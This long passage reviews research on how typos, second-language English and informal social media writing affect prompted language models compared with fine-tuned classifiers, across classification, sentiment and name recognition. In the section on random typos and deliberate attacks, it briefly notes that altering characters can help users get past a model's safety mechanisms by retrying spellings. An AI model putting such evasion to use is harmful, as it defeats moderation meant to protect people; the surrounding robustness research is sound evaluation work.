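Errors that barely change average accuracy can still make individual answers less trustworthy. Most of the answers that went from right to wrong were ones where the model had already been close to choosing another option. Yu and colleagues also looked at the probability a model gave its chosen answer, which people often use to decide which answers to check. Heavy damage to the text lowered Qwen3-14B's overall accuracy by only 1.3 points. But when the model gave its answer a probability of around 46%, it was right 34% of the time on the heavily damaged text,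 compared with 51% on the original.

In Japanese, one wrong key can do much more damage. People usually type the pronunciation in Latin letters, and software called an input method editor converts it into Japanese characters. Typing "sanak" instead of "sanka", the word for participation, produces a meaningless string. Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, simulated such errors in 384 multiple-choice questions and tested eleven models on them, with five error-free examples in each prompt. They altered 10% of the characters or words that each type of error could affect.

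Swapping letters before conversion lowered average accuracy from 60.9% to 56.2%, and replacing letters lowered it to 54.2%. On a set of commonsense questions, the same two errors lowered accuracy by 11 and 12 points. Choosing the wrong word with the right pronunciation lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points overall. One altered question began with "original sin" instead of "currently", since both are pronounced "genzai", and the model still identified the games console it was about.

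Two further errors, typing English words in Japanese mode and using wide versions of Latin letters and digits, had almost no effect on average. The 8-billion-parameter Swallow model scored 93.8% on the commonsense questions in their original form, and the same under these two errors and the wrong-word error. As with lower-casing in MASSIVE, many of the questions may have contained nothing to alter, because the first two errors can only occur where a question contains Latin letters or digits, and the wrong-word test only covered words from a prepared list.

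### Typos combined with second-language English

Real writers often make several kinds of error at once. Liu and colleagues rewrote their English prompts to resemble the writing of beginners with one of eight first languages, including Arabic, French and Japanese. The rewriting rules dropped articles, changed word order, broke subject-verb agreement and simplified the wording. They then added typos to these prompts to test whether the combined loss in accuracy exceeded the sum of the separate losses.

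On maths, the Arabic-style rewriting lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 25.1 points and typos at the 70% rate lowered it by 5.8. Together they lowered it by 32.2 points, slightly more than the sum of 30.9. Averaged over all models, languages and typo rates, the combined loss on maths was almost exactly the sum of the separate losses. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3 lost about 11 points less than the sum. On the open-ended tasks, the combined loss was above the sum for some models and below it for others. Scores for typos alone are therefore a poor guide to how models handle text that also has other problems.

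The size of the second-language effect is less certain. When the raters checked samples of the rewritten prompts, only 60–73% kept both the meaning and the key information, depending on the language, which is about as low as for the heaviest typos. Much of GPT-5.2's fall from 96.8% to 71.7% on the Arabic-style problems could therefore come from problems that lost information needed to solve them. Liu and colleagues also stress that the rewriting is synthetic and does not represent how real learners write.

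### Artificial typos and natural errors

A program that generates typos may make errors that people rarely make and miss common ones. Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi instead collected errors from Wikipedia's edit history for *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025). When an edit replaced a word with one that differed by a single character, they recorded the pair as an error and its correction. They searched 320,000 pages and found 9,370 pairs in English and thousands more in each of five other languages. They then inserted the errors into test sentences, replacing 9–15% of the words.

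All nine models in this study were fine-tuned on clean labelled data, and none was prompted. They ranged in size from mBERT, with 179 million parameters, to a version of mT5 with 13 billion. On average, the largest mT5 lost the least, 2.3 points, and the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM lost the most, 4.3. The models lost 4 to 6 points on natural language inference and less than one on intent classification. They lost 2 to 8 on name recognition, but Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues generated the errors for that task with a keyboard simulator, because Wikipedia's edits contained few misspelled names.

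The small loss on intent classification does not show that fine-tuned models cope better with typos than the prompted models on MASSIVE. The fine-tuned models were tested on SNIPS, an easy dataset with only seven intents, and got about 98–99% of the clean commands right. Even without any training examples, 32 of the 41 models tested by Ganesh and colleagues exceeded 80% on SNIPS.

Zhao and colleagues compared the Wikipedia errors with MulTypo and with random typos that ignore the keyboard, using a single prompted model, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B. They tested English, German, French and Hindi. The differences were largest on maths:

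| Typo rate | Random typos | Wikipedia errors | MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.9% | 53.3% | 53.8% |
| 40% | 26.0% | 36.2% | 42.7% |
| 70% | 12.0% | 16.4% | 38.8% |

Across five tasks at three error rates, MulTypo did the least harm in 12 of 15 comparisons. Wikipedia errors did less harm than random typos in 8 of the 15 and more in the other 7. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models handle realistic errors better because they have seen similar ones in training. The maths scores fit this explanation, but the Wikipedia results on other tasks give it little support.

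Part of the difference may come from what each method can change. MulTypo leaves numbers intact, and a maths problem with a damaged number may be impossible to answer correctly. The Wikipedia collection also includes errors other than typos. Some of its pairs correct grammar, such as "veut" for "veux" in French, and others replace a word with one of a different meaning. A natural error can therefore be harder to repair than an artificial one, because the result is a real word and doesn't look misspelled.

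Both studies tested natural language inference with the Wikipedia errors, so their results allow a rough comparison between prompting and fine-tuning. The prompted Gemma 3 4B scored 57.7% over the four languages with errors in about a tenth of the words. In the same languages and with a similar share of errors, the fine-tuned mT5 model closest to it in size averaged 81.0%, and the much smaller fine-tuned mBERT averaged 70.9%. The two teams ran their tests separately, and stronger prompted models exist. Still, the fine-tuned models' lead was several times larger than the five or six points they lost because of the errors.

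Fine-tuning on misspelled text narrows the gap between clean and noisy scores, partly by lowering the clean scores. When Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned BLOOM this way for name recognition, the English gap shrank from 6.1 points of F1 to 3.4. The score on noisy text rose only from 39.6 to 40.1, while the score on clean text fell from 45.7 to 43.5. Spanish benefited more, gaining 2.7 points on noisy text and losing 2.0 on clean text. The trade is worthwhile only if enough of the incoming text is misspelled.

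### Correcting the text first

Another option is to correct the input instead of changing the model. Yu and colleagues ran their French questions through LanguageTool, a rule-based spelling and grammar checker, before giving them to six models. On the heavily damaged questions, this raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.9 points, recovering between about a fifth and three fifths of the loss, depending on the model. Qwen3-8B's accuracy, for example, fell from 74.0% to 72.2% on the damaged questions and rose to 73.1% after correction.

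The test favoured the checker because Yu and colleagues accepted only suggestions that matched the three kinds of error they had introduced. Nobody could filter suggestions so neatly with real messages. Even so, correcting the lightly damaged questions slightly lowered Gemma 3 12B's accuracy, from 75.7% to 75.5%. On informal posts, a checker would also have to leave slang, names and deliberate respellings alone.

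A language model can clean up noisy text itself. In *GSM-Noise*, Zhang and colleagues had models rewrite noisy maths problems before solving them. Prompting the models to do this improved results by 2–12%. Training them to do it sometimes helped more, with gains of 4–13% from training on examples and 3–25% from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens the successful ones. Someone who cannot change the model's weights can use only the prompting method.

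These gains are larger than the French ones, but they reflect more than corrected spelling, because the rewriting step also removes irrelevant details and puts the main points of the problem in order. The French study, where the benefit was under one point, is more relevant to deciding whether to add a spellchecker to a prompted classifier.

### Random typos and deliberate attacks

Older studies seem to disagree about whether typos matter, but they measured different things. *PromptRobust* (2023), a benchmark of altered prompts, looked for the most damaging changes to the instructions and showed that small changes could greatly reduce a model's performance. In *Robustness of Large Language Models to Perturbations in Text* (2024), Singh and colleagues added errors to the texts that the models had to process and concluded that generative models are quite robust to noise.

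A model loses much more accuracy when a test searches for the most harmful change than when it makes a random one. Suppose there are 20 possible typos in a question, and each has a 5% chance of making the model answer wrongly. One random typo then lowers accuracy by about 5 points. If the chances are independent, an attacker who can try all 20 will find at least one typo that causes a wrong answer in 64% of the questions (1 − 0.95²⁰).

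The position of a typo also matters, because a misspelling in the instruction is present for every post in the test, while one in a post affects only the answer for that post. Most of the recent experiments above kept the instructions free of errors. That is realistic for a company that writes one prompt carefully and applies it to thousands of messages, but less so for a chatbot, where the user also writes the instruction.

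For ordinary labelling, losses from random or natural errors are the more useful estimate, since most writers are not trying to fool the model. Content moderation is different because some writers are. Mibayashi and Ohshima point out that changing individual characters can also help users get around a model's safety mechanisms, and someone who wants to do that can keep trying spellings until one works.

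## Do prompted models match fine-tuned classifiers on social media posts?

Prompted models match fine-tuned classifiers on some social media tasks, especially sentiment, and fall well behind on others. The comparisons in this section cover labels for whole posts and use real posts rather than clean text with added errors. This makes them realistic but makes any gap harder to explain. A fine-tuned classifier is trained on examples that show both how the posts are written and how annotators applied the labels, so a prompted model can score lower even if informal wording causes none of its errors.

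### The size of the gap

Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, found a wide gap between prompted and fine-tuned models on Reddit comments. The comments were about three claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact rates as false or mostly false: that one billionaire couple owns almost all the water in California, that Donald Trump told Americans to drink or inject bleach to cure COVID-19, and that a man's knuckle tattoos prove he belonged to the gang MS-13. Two annotators sorted 900 comments into "belief" (the comment spreads the claim or treats it as credible), "fact-check" (it corrects the claim) and "other". Each claim had 100 comments of each type.

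Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, on 240 comments per claim and tested them on the other 60, rotating the comments so that each was in the test set once. The fine-tuned models reached a macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the labels) of 0.59 and 0.62. The best of seven zero-shot models, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 0.50 on the same comments. Random guessing would give about 0.33.

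The gap was much smaller on tweets about disasters. Imran, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs on Crisis-Related Microblogs*, used 15,160 test tweets from HumAID, a dataset covering 19 earthquakes, hurricanes, wildfires and floods between 2016 and 2019. Their prompt defined nine categories, such as "injured or dead people". With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4o had a macro-F1 of 0.762, GPT-4 0.750 and GPT-3.5 0.661. The open models scored lower. Mistral 7B had 0.628, Llama 2 13B 0.562 and Llama 3 8B 0.534.

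The supervised score in that study, 0.78 for a fine-tuned RoBERTa, comes from an earlier paper on HumAID. The two tests differ slightly because HumAID has a tenth category, "other relevant information", which Imran and colleagues left out. A catch-all category is usually hard to separate from the rest, so RoBERTa would probably have scored higher without it. GPT-4o's true lag is therefore probably more than two points.

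On a third task, whether the prompted or fine-tuned models did better depended on the question and the measure. In *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text*, Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum (2026) asked people to rate how trustworthy, sociable and competent a text makes its target seem. The targets were politicians, such as Hillary Clinton, and groups, such as atheists. About 90% of the 1,633 text-target pairs come from a 2016 collection of tweets on controversial topics, and the rest from a corpus of social media posts, blogs and books. The fine-tuned model was BERTweet, which was trained on an unusual amount of informal text. According to *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026), its developers trained it from scratch on about 850 million English tweets and built its vocabulary from tweets too.

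When Ayesh and colleagues grouped the ratings into low, neutral and high, zero-shot GPT-4o was the most accurate on trust (86%, against 81% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for BERTweet). GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead on sociability (83%, against 81% for BERTweet), but the test set had only about 330 pairs, so a difference of two points means little. BERTweet was more accurate than GPT-4o on competence (74% against 63%), and it also beat GPT-5.2 on competence when the original seven-point scale was used (36% against 28%).

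BERTweet did worse than GPT-4o on F1, scoring 0.59 against 0.78 on trust, for example. The paper describes its F1 as weighted by how common each label is, but a weighted score could hardly be 20 points below accuracy, so these figures are probably plain averages over the three labels. If so, BERTweet most likely got few of the neutral texts right. Neutral texts make up only 5–10% of the data, so missing them barely lowers accuracy, but their F1 makes up a third of the average. The prompted model is therefore the better choice for finding neutral texts, even where BERTweet is more accurate overall.

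### Why belief was hard to detect

On Reddit, the fine-tuned models outperformed the prompted models most at detecting belief. Lee and colleagues attribute this to belief tending to be implicit in anger or sarcasm, whereas a comment that corrects a claim often cites a source or begins with "actually". The fine-tuned models also scored lower on belief than on fact-checks (RoBERTa's F1 scores were 0.52 and 0.71), which supports this explanation.

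But the annotators also used "belief" more broadly than the word suggests. For the water claim, it covered outrage, hostility to billionaires and calls to action. For the bleach claim, it included ridicule and political humour. An invented comment such as "tax these people into the ground" would count as belief under a post about the water, although it asserts nothing false. The fine-tuned models could learn this usage from labelled comments. The prompted models had to choose between "spreads misinformation", "corrects misinformation" and "provides neutral or unrelated commentary", and the first of these fits such a comment poorly.

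Lee and colleagues also ran the zero-shot models with six more specific labels per claim and then merged the answers into the original three. For the water claim, both "outrage" and "endorse" counted as belief. The scores for specific labels below are averages over the three claims:

| Model | Belief F1, general labels | Belief F1, specific labels | Macro-F1, general labels | Macro-F1, specific labels |
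|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.52 | – | 0.62 | – |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 0.52 | – | 0.59 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Gemini Flash Lite 2.5 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

With specific labels, all three commercial models detected belief about as well as the fine-tuned ones. The overall gap between Sonnet and RoBERTa shrank from 0.20 to 0.05, but Haiku did not improve overall because it now did badly on "other". The comparison slightly favors the prompted models, since Lee and colleagues wrote the specific labels after reading the annotated comments. Someone starting on a new topic would also have to read some comments before writing labels, but would not need to annotate hundreds of them.

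Lee and colleagues attribute Sonnet's low score with general labels to safety training, which may make the model less likely to label a comment as spreading misinformation. Refusals can't explain the score, because Sonnet refused to label only five of the 900 comments and an older version labelled those. A broader tendency to avoid the label could explain it, but so could the mismatch between "spreads misinformation" and what the annotators called belief.

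### Hashtags, emoji and typos

Imran and colleagues tested whether features of informal text are associated with more errors. They counted typos, hashtags, emoji and other features in each tweet and used logistic regression to estimate how each count relates to the odds of a correct label. For zero-shot GPT-4o, each additional hashtag was associated with about 3% higher odds of a correct label, and longer tweets with slightly lower odds. The coefficients for face and heart emoji were positive but not statistically distinguishable from zero.

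Each typo lowered GPT-4o's odds of a correct label by about 6%. At GPT-4o's accuracy of 80%, that is about 0.9 percentage points per typo (95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 0.1). The effect was not statistically significant for GPT-4o or for Mistral, the other model with a published regression, although the abstract describes typos as a vulnerability. A loss of about one point would still fit the experiments with artificial typos, where strong models lost little accuracy at realistic error rates.

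The regression cannot show that any of these features causes errors. Heart emoji are common in messages of sympathy, which GPT-4o labels well anyway, and numbers are common in reports of deaths and injuries. The analysis did not account for a tweet's category, so a feature may look helpful only because it occurs in easy tweets. Imran and colleagues also found more errors in tweets with hashtags in the middle than in tweets with hashtags at the end. They suggest that hashtags in the middle interrupt the sentence, but the two groups of tweets may differ in other ways.

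Some of GPT-4o's most common errors had little to do with informal language and could also occur with well-edited tweets. It classified 24% of the tweets labelled "requests or urgent needs" as "rescue volunteering or donation effort", often because it confused a general call for donations with an effort already under way.

### Examples in the prompt

Giving prompted models a few labelled examples, which can show how annotators use their labels, rarely helped on crisis tweets. GPT-4o's macro-F1 fell from 0.762 with no examples to 0.737 with ten per category, and Mistral's fell from 0.628 to 0.521. GPT-3.5 was an exception, as its score rose from 0.661 to 0.699 with one example per category.

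The ratings of trust, sociability and competence show a similar pattern. When the options were low, neutral and high, adding five examples to the prompt lowered accuracy on trust for all six models and on sociability for five of them. GPT-4o fell from 86% to 77% on trust. The effect on competence was mixed. On the seven-point scale, however, examples raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on sociability from 31% to 40%. Ayesh and colleagues examined 102 texts where the examples had led GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 to the wrong rating. The models often defaulted to "neutral" or took sarcasm literally.

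Examples worked better in *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (Alim, Tamim and colleagues, 2026), a study of Bangla comments on Facebook and YouTube during the 2024 uprising in Bangladesh. Seven examples raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on sentiment from 71% to 76%, just above the 74.7% of BanglaBERT, a fine-tuned model. The examples included sarcastic and politically implicit comments. Annotators had to label sarcasm as negative, a rule the models may have learned only from the examples. Most of the smaller models also improved, some only slightly. Fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on about 140,000 comments gave the best result, 78.4%.

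### Separating style from labelling rules

Informal style does not seem to be the main obstacle for prompted models, since how they compare with fine-tuned models depends on what is asked about the same posts. *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (Parikh, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, given five examples retrieved for each tweet, against a fine-tuned DeBERTa model on marking tweets that make a scientific claim, refer to a study or mention a scientific entity, such as a university. GPT-4o had a higher F1 on references to studies (0.89 to 0.82) but a lower one on scientific entities (0.77 to 0.87). The test had only 137 tweets, 26 of them with references, so the exact differences are uncertain. But the hashtags and abbreviations were the same for every label, and BERTweet and GPT-4o showed a similar split on competence and trust.

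To test the effect of style directly, researchers could rewrite each post in standard English, have people confirm that the original label still fits, and compare both kinds of model on both versions. The fine-tuned model would need separate training on each version, or it would face a domain shift that the prompted model does not. If the fine-tuned model scored 80% and the prompted model 70% on the original posts, and 81% and 73% on the rewritten ones, the gap would shrink from ten points to eight, so style would account for about two points. Researchers could then give the prompted model the annotators' full instructions to measure how much of the remaining eight points comes from labeling rules missing from the prompt.

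Some studies in this section change the information the model gets about the labels, but none rewrites the posts. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) measured sentiment in 18.6 million tweets that mention scientific papers. GPT-4o-mini classified 47.9% of them as neutral when the prompt did not define the labels, and 72.3% when it did. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on sentiment in tweets classified 78.3% as neutral. Defining the labels therefore removed about four fifths of the difference between the two models' shares of neutral tweets, although the tweets stayed the same.

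Nobody labelled these tweets by hand, so the results measure agreement between the models, not accuracy. Most of the disputed tweets announce or promote a paper without expressing an obvious feeling. Whether such a tweet counts as positive or neutral depends on the threshold for positive, and the definitions brought GPT-4o-mini's threshold close to RoBERTa's.

In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) compared Jev with the published methods on 46 English test sets with human labels, taken from recent papers. Jev is a "typed decision model" that returns a probability for each answer option instead of writing text. Without any labelled examples, it matched or beat the published method on all eight test sets where that method had not been trained on the paper's own labels, but on only 4 of the 38 where it had. Those 38 also included harder tasks, some with hundreds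 of labels, so training does not explain the whole difference.

Jev fell short on 34 test sets, and Šuppa and Kopčan name unstated annotation rules as the main cause on 18 of them. In one hate-speech dataset, for example, "Incitement to Violence" also covers posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev took the label literally and gave it to 85 posts, while the annotators gave it to 150. A language model drafted these diagnoses and one of the two researchers checked them, so they are informed judgements rather than measurements.

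Stating the missing rules helped, but not by much. Adding sentences that spell them out raised Jev's score by 2.5 points on average. A fuller search, which used 500 labelled training examples to find better questions and combined Jev's answers with a simple statistical model, added 14.4 points:

| Task on social media posts | Jev, instructions only | Jev, after the search | Published method |
|---|---|---|---|
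| Stance (for, against or neutral) | 60.7 | 77.0 | 81.2 |
| Type of implicit hate speech | 41.9 | 61.2 | 60.0 |

The search never changed Jev's weights, so the model must already have been able to read these posts well enough to reach the higher scores. It lacked information about the labels, and much of that information is apparently hard to put into a sentence. Even when it is written down, models may ignore it. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) reports that models of this kind tend to follow an option's name even when the written definition conflicts with it.

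*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested models on rating the sentiment of tweets about two US Supreme Court decisions. A RoBERTa model built for sentiment on Twitter reached a correlation of 0.66 with three experts' ratings, while a prompted GPT-4 reached 0.79. The RoBERTa model had been trained on tweets but apparently not on these experts' labels, and training on the style alone was not enough to outperform GPT-4. GPT-4 is also far larger, which may explain the whole difference.

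In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), four classifiers fine-tuned on labels from a language model kept about 98% of the F1 they reached with human labels. Both versions learned from the same kind of tweets, so the remaining 2% reflects the labels rather than the writing style. The language model must have applied the categories in this task much as the annotators did, and a prompt would probably have conveyed those categories well.

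### Current models and sentiment

The models in the Reddit and crisis studies are no longer the strongest available. Baral, Nepal and Basnet (2026, *NEPSEE*) tested more recent ones in October 2026 on tweets by Nepali politicians and journalists. They split the tweets into sentences and fine-tuned nine publicly available models on 2,235 of these sentences. With three labels (negative, neutral and positive), zero-shot Claude Opus 5.5 scored a macro-F1 of 0.896 on the 479 test sentences, and the best fine-tuned model, NepBERTa, scored 0.877. The difference was not statistically significant, and both models labelled 89.1% of the sentences correctly.

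With five labels, Claude scored 0.838 and NepBERTa 0.721. Their accuracy was again almost identical (86.2% and 86.3%), so Claude's lead came from the rare extreme labels. Only 14 training sentences had "strongly negative" as their only label, which was too few for NepBERTa to learn from, while Claude could rely on the ordinary meaning of the words.

The conditions suited prompting. The prompt repeated the annotators' instructions, and the test included only sentences whose polarity both annotators agreed on. They had often disagreed about what counts as neutral. Of the sentences both labelled, one annotator chose neutral for 45% and the other for 29.5%. A model fine-tuned on one annotator's labels could have learned that person's threshold, which the instructions didn't state, so removing the disputed sentences took away an advantage that fine-tuning often has. The tweets also came from public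 figures, whose spelling may be more careful than most people's.

*Text Classification in the LLM Era* (Vajjala and Shimangaud, 2025) compared zero-shot GPT-4 with classifiers trained on full datasets in eight languages. GPT-4 was better at classifying tweets by sentiment, but worse at classifying Bible verses by topic and voice commands by topic and by intent. The tweets were the most informal texts, so informality can't explain why GPT-4 did worse on the other tasks. The sentiment task had only three labels, all with familiar meanings, whereas the intent task had 60.

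The number of labelled posts that fine-tuning needs to beat prompting also varies. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuned models needed about 100 labelled examples on average to match prompted ones, but sometimes thousands to beat zero-shot prompting on tasks with two labels. Šuppa and Kopčan selected 13 tasks on which Jev had scored below the published methods. They fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.8-27B on 500 examples per task and used additional examples to choose the best version. Fine-tuning closed a median of 97% of the gap, compared with 72% for the search over Jev's questions. Fine-tuning took about an hour on a high-end graphics processor, while the search took 11 minutes and cost $1.66.

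## Can prompted models label and correct single words in informal text?

Large prompted models can find names in tweets better than a fine-tuned BERT if the prompt contains labelled examples. They can also rewrite non-standard words about as well as a fine-tuned model when a trained detector first picks out the words to rewrite. Prompting is harder for both tasks because they need an answer for every word instead of one label for the whole post.

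### One answer per word

Take another invented post:

> miss hope n the boston red sox already #boston

A model that judges the mood of this post gives one answer. A model that looks for names has to decide about all nine words:

| Word | miss | hope | n | the | boston | red | sox | already | #boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | – | person | – | – | organisation (start) | organisation | organisation | – | – |

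These labels follow the guidelines of Jiang and colleagues, whose annotators treated a team as a single organisation and never counted hashtags or @mentions as names. The labels also assume that the writer has a friend called Hope. Because "hope" isn't capitalised, the writer could instead be saying that they feel discouraged, in which case the word isn't a name.

Many studies count a name as found only if the model gets both its type and its exact boundaries right. For example, a model that marks "hope" as a person and "the boston red sox" as an organisation identifies both names and their types, but the second answer is scored as wrong because the correct label is "boston red sox", without "the". That answer counts as both a false positive and a missed name, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5.

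People disagree about such decisions too. When Jiang and colleagues compared their annotators' labels, agreement was an F1 of 70.7 overall, 84.6 for names of people and only 50.9 for the miscellaneous category, which includes nationalities, film titles and slogans such as "Just Do It". BERTweet, fine-tuned on these tweets, scored about 74 against the final labels, which combined the answers of at least three annotators per tweet. The two overall scores don't measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that many of the model's remaining errors are on words that people also find hard to label.

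A prompted model can learn the annotators' rules only from its prompt, because nothing about "#boston" itself reveals that hashtags don't count.

### Getting the labels out of the model

A prompted model answers in text, so the answer needs a format that lets a program extract the labels. Early models were very sensitive to the format. Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Prompting Language Models for Linguistic Structure*, had models label sentences one word at a time. GPT-J, a model with about 6 billion parameters, normally repeated each word next to its label. When it wrote only the labels, its score for names fell by 79%, presumably because it failed to keep track of which word to label next.

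Blevins and colleagues let the largest GPT-3 model write its whole answer without constraining the format, and it often broke the format on longer sentences. With ten demonstrations, it labelled 66% of words with the right part of speech, or 78% counting only the output before the format errors. They also found that a 20-billion-parameter model marked too many ordinary words as names.

Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, had the model copy the sentence and put tags around each name. Copying keeps each label next to its word, but it could cause trouble with informal text, because a model that changes "nite" to "night" while copying produces a sentence that no longer matches the original.

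Newer models have less trouble producing the required output format, at least on formal text. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) tested nine open models on medical case reports, with and without a constraint that forced the output into a fixed structure. Excluding two reasoning-oriented set-ups, the constraint changed F1 by −0.014 to +0.008.

### Capitals as evidence

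Zhang and colleagues found that language models rely too much on capitals to identify names. Models of all sizes often mistook capitalised phrases such as "Table 1", "Section 3" and "The University" for names. These errors involve misleading capitals, so they don't show how many names a model misses when capitals are missing.

When a name isn't capitalized, a model can identify it only from the name itself and the words around it. Epure and Hennequin (2021), in *Probing Pre-trained Auto-regressive Language Models for Named Entity Typing and Recognition*, gave GPT-2 four examples at a time and found that it seemed to rely more on the name than on the context. It also did badly on names containing words that were absent from its training text. If newer models work in a similar way, they should recognize "boston red sox" fairly reliably in lower case, because the words themselves identify the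 team. They would be more likely to miss "hope" as a person's name, because only the context can show that it is one.

The GPT-2 experiment can't show how much the capital letter alone contributes. To test unfamiliar names, Epure and Hennequin replaced the real ones with random lowercase strings, which removed both the familiar word and the capital letter at once.

### Names in tweets

Fine-tuned models set the standard on this task before prompting became common. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Contextualized Embeddings for Sequence Labeling*, Han and Eisenstein (2019) fine-tuned BERT on news stories with labelled names and tested it on tweets from a 2016 contest. The task was to find the names without classifying them by type. The model's F1 was 57.7, compared with 64.3 for BERT fine-tuned on tweets. Training BERT on a million unlabelled tweets before fine-tuning it on the news stories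 raised its F1 to 60.0.

The news version found more of the names than the tweet version did (67% against 62%), but its precision was lower. Only 51% of the stretches it marked were names, against 66% for the tweet version. This was a test of domain shift, and tweets differ from news in their topics and names as well as their spelling, so informal writing may account for only part of the gap.

Prompted models can now do better than a fine-tuned BERT on tweets. Zhang and colleagues gave seven models up to 500 demonstrations at a time and compared them with BERT, fine-tuned on each full training set. Of their four datasets, only WNUT 2017 consists of social media posts. One of the others is news and two are about films and restaurants, although Epure and Hennequin class the film set as noisy text too. These are the F1 scores of six of the models on WNUT 2017, with exact boundaries required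 and with demonstrations that share words with the input:

| Model | No demonstrations | 5 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.9 | 55.3 | 56.4 | 59.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.1 | 48.5 | 54.5 | 57.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 37.5 | 46.5 | 49.4 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.0 | 37.0 | 49.5 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.5 | 17.8 | 32.5 | 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 34.8 |

Fine-tuned BERT scored 50.3. GPT-4o beat that score with five demonstrations, and the other three large models did so with 500 or fewer. The two small models always scored well below it. Without demonstrations, Qwen2.5 7B found only 8% of the names.

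BERT was a fairly weak baseline here. Zhang and colleagues list only 1,000 training sentences for WNUT 2017, compared with about 14,000 for the news dataset, and they used standard BERT rather than a version trained on tweets. GPT-4o needed about 50 retrieved demonstrations to overtake BERT on news. Its quicker success on tweets may therefore be due more to the shortage of labelled tweets than to any particular strength with informal text.

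Randomly chosen demonstrations worked nearly as well as retrieved ones when there were many of them. For GPT-4o, retrieval scored 3.0 points higher than random selection with five demonstrations, but 1.7 points higher with 500. Those 500 demonstrations made up half of the training set, so the two methods had little room to select different examples.

Even the best score on WNUT 2017 is low. With 500 retrieved demonstrations, GPT-4o missed 39% of the names, and 43% of what it marked was wrong. On news, the same set-up reached an F1 of 91.1, which is 32 points higher. This gap can't be attributed to informal spelling alone, because the WNUT 2017 contest was designed to test new and emerging names, which are hard in any style of writing, and its labels cover six types instead of four.

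Scores also vary widely between collections of tweets. *A Reasoning Paradigm for Named Entity Recognition* (2025) reports that ChatGPT scored 61.8 on the Broad Twitter dataset but 40.1 on TweetNER7. The paper's own model, trained on examples of name recognition with the reasoning written out, scored 76.0 and 52.5. Both models scored more than 20 points lower on TweetNER7, so the choice of tweets and labels made a bigger difference than the choice of model.

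Fine-tuned models still do better when the target is less familiar than a name. In *Inference Gap in Domain Expertise and Machine Intelligence in Named Entity Recognition* (2025), models had to mark the social and clinical effects of drug use that people described in social media posts. A fine-tuned DeBERTa reached an F1 of 0.61, while GPT-4o reached 0.44 with three examples in its prompt. The 95% confidence interval for DeBERTa runs from 0.43 to 0.62, so the true gap could be much smaller. But a gap is plausible, because a phrase that describes a consequence has no obvious start or end, and three examples show a model little about where the annotators placed those boundaries.

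*Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) points out that most earlier tests of language models on this task used closed models such as ChatGPT without examples. The results on WNUT 2017 show how much such tests can underestimate prompting. The tests also leave out fine-tuning a large model. On the Japanese case reports, all eight fine-tuned language models with at least 13 billion parameters beat both BERT-based systems.

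Putting hundreds of examples in every prompt is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues also used a prompted model to produce training data. They gave DeepSeek-V3 100 labelled sentences, had it label 2,000 more, and fine-tuned BERT on the result. BERT reached an average F1 of 83.0 across five subject areas, compared with 79.4 for prompting directly with 100 examples. Having the language model check its labels for one kind of error at a time raised BERT's score to 84.8. A general request to find and fix mistakes was less reliable in early trials, as the model often deleted correct names simply because the prompt told it to look for errors. All these sentences came from Wikipedia, and tweets could be harder to label this way.

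### Personal details in messy messages

Companies often need to find and remove names, addresses and card numbers in messages before storing them. In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) tested how well three systems find these details. The first was Qwen2.5 3B, a small language model given instructions but no examples. The second was spaCy, a general-purpose name finder. The third was Microsoft's Presidio, which uses fixed patterns for things like card numbers and spaCy for names.

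The test messages came from templates filled with invented details. Ten templates were tidy and 56 were messy, with eight for each of seven kinds of messiness, such as typos, missing punctuation, abbreviations and casual chat. On the tidy messages, Qwen had an F1 of 0.921, Presidio 0.818 and spaCy 0.755. On the 80 messages with typos, the scores were 0.869, 0.659 and 0.522. Qwen scored highest on both sets, and its score fell the least.

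Nobody had trained spaCy or Presidio on messages like these, so the result favours a prompted model over off-the-shelf tools but doesn't show how a prompted model would compare with one fine-tuned for the domain.

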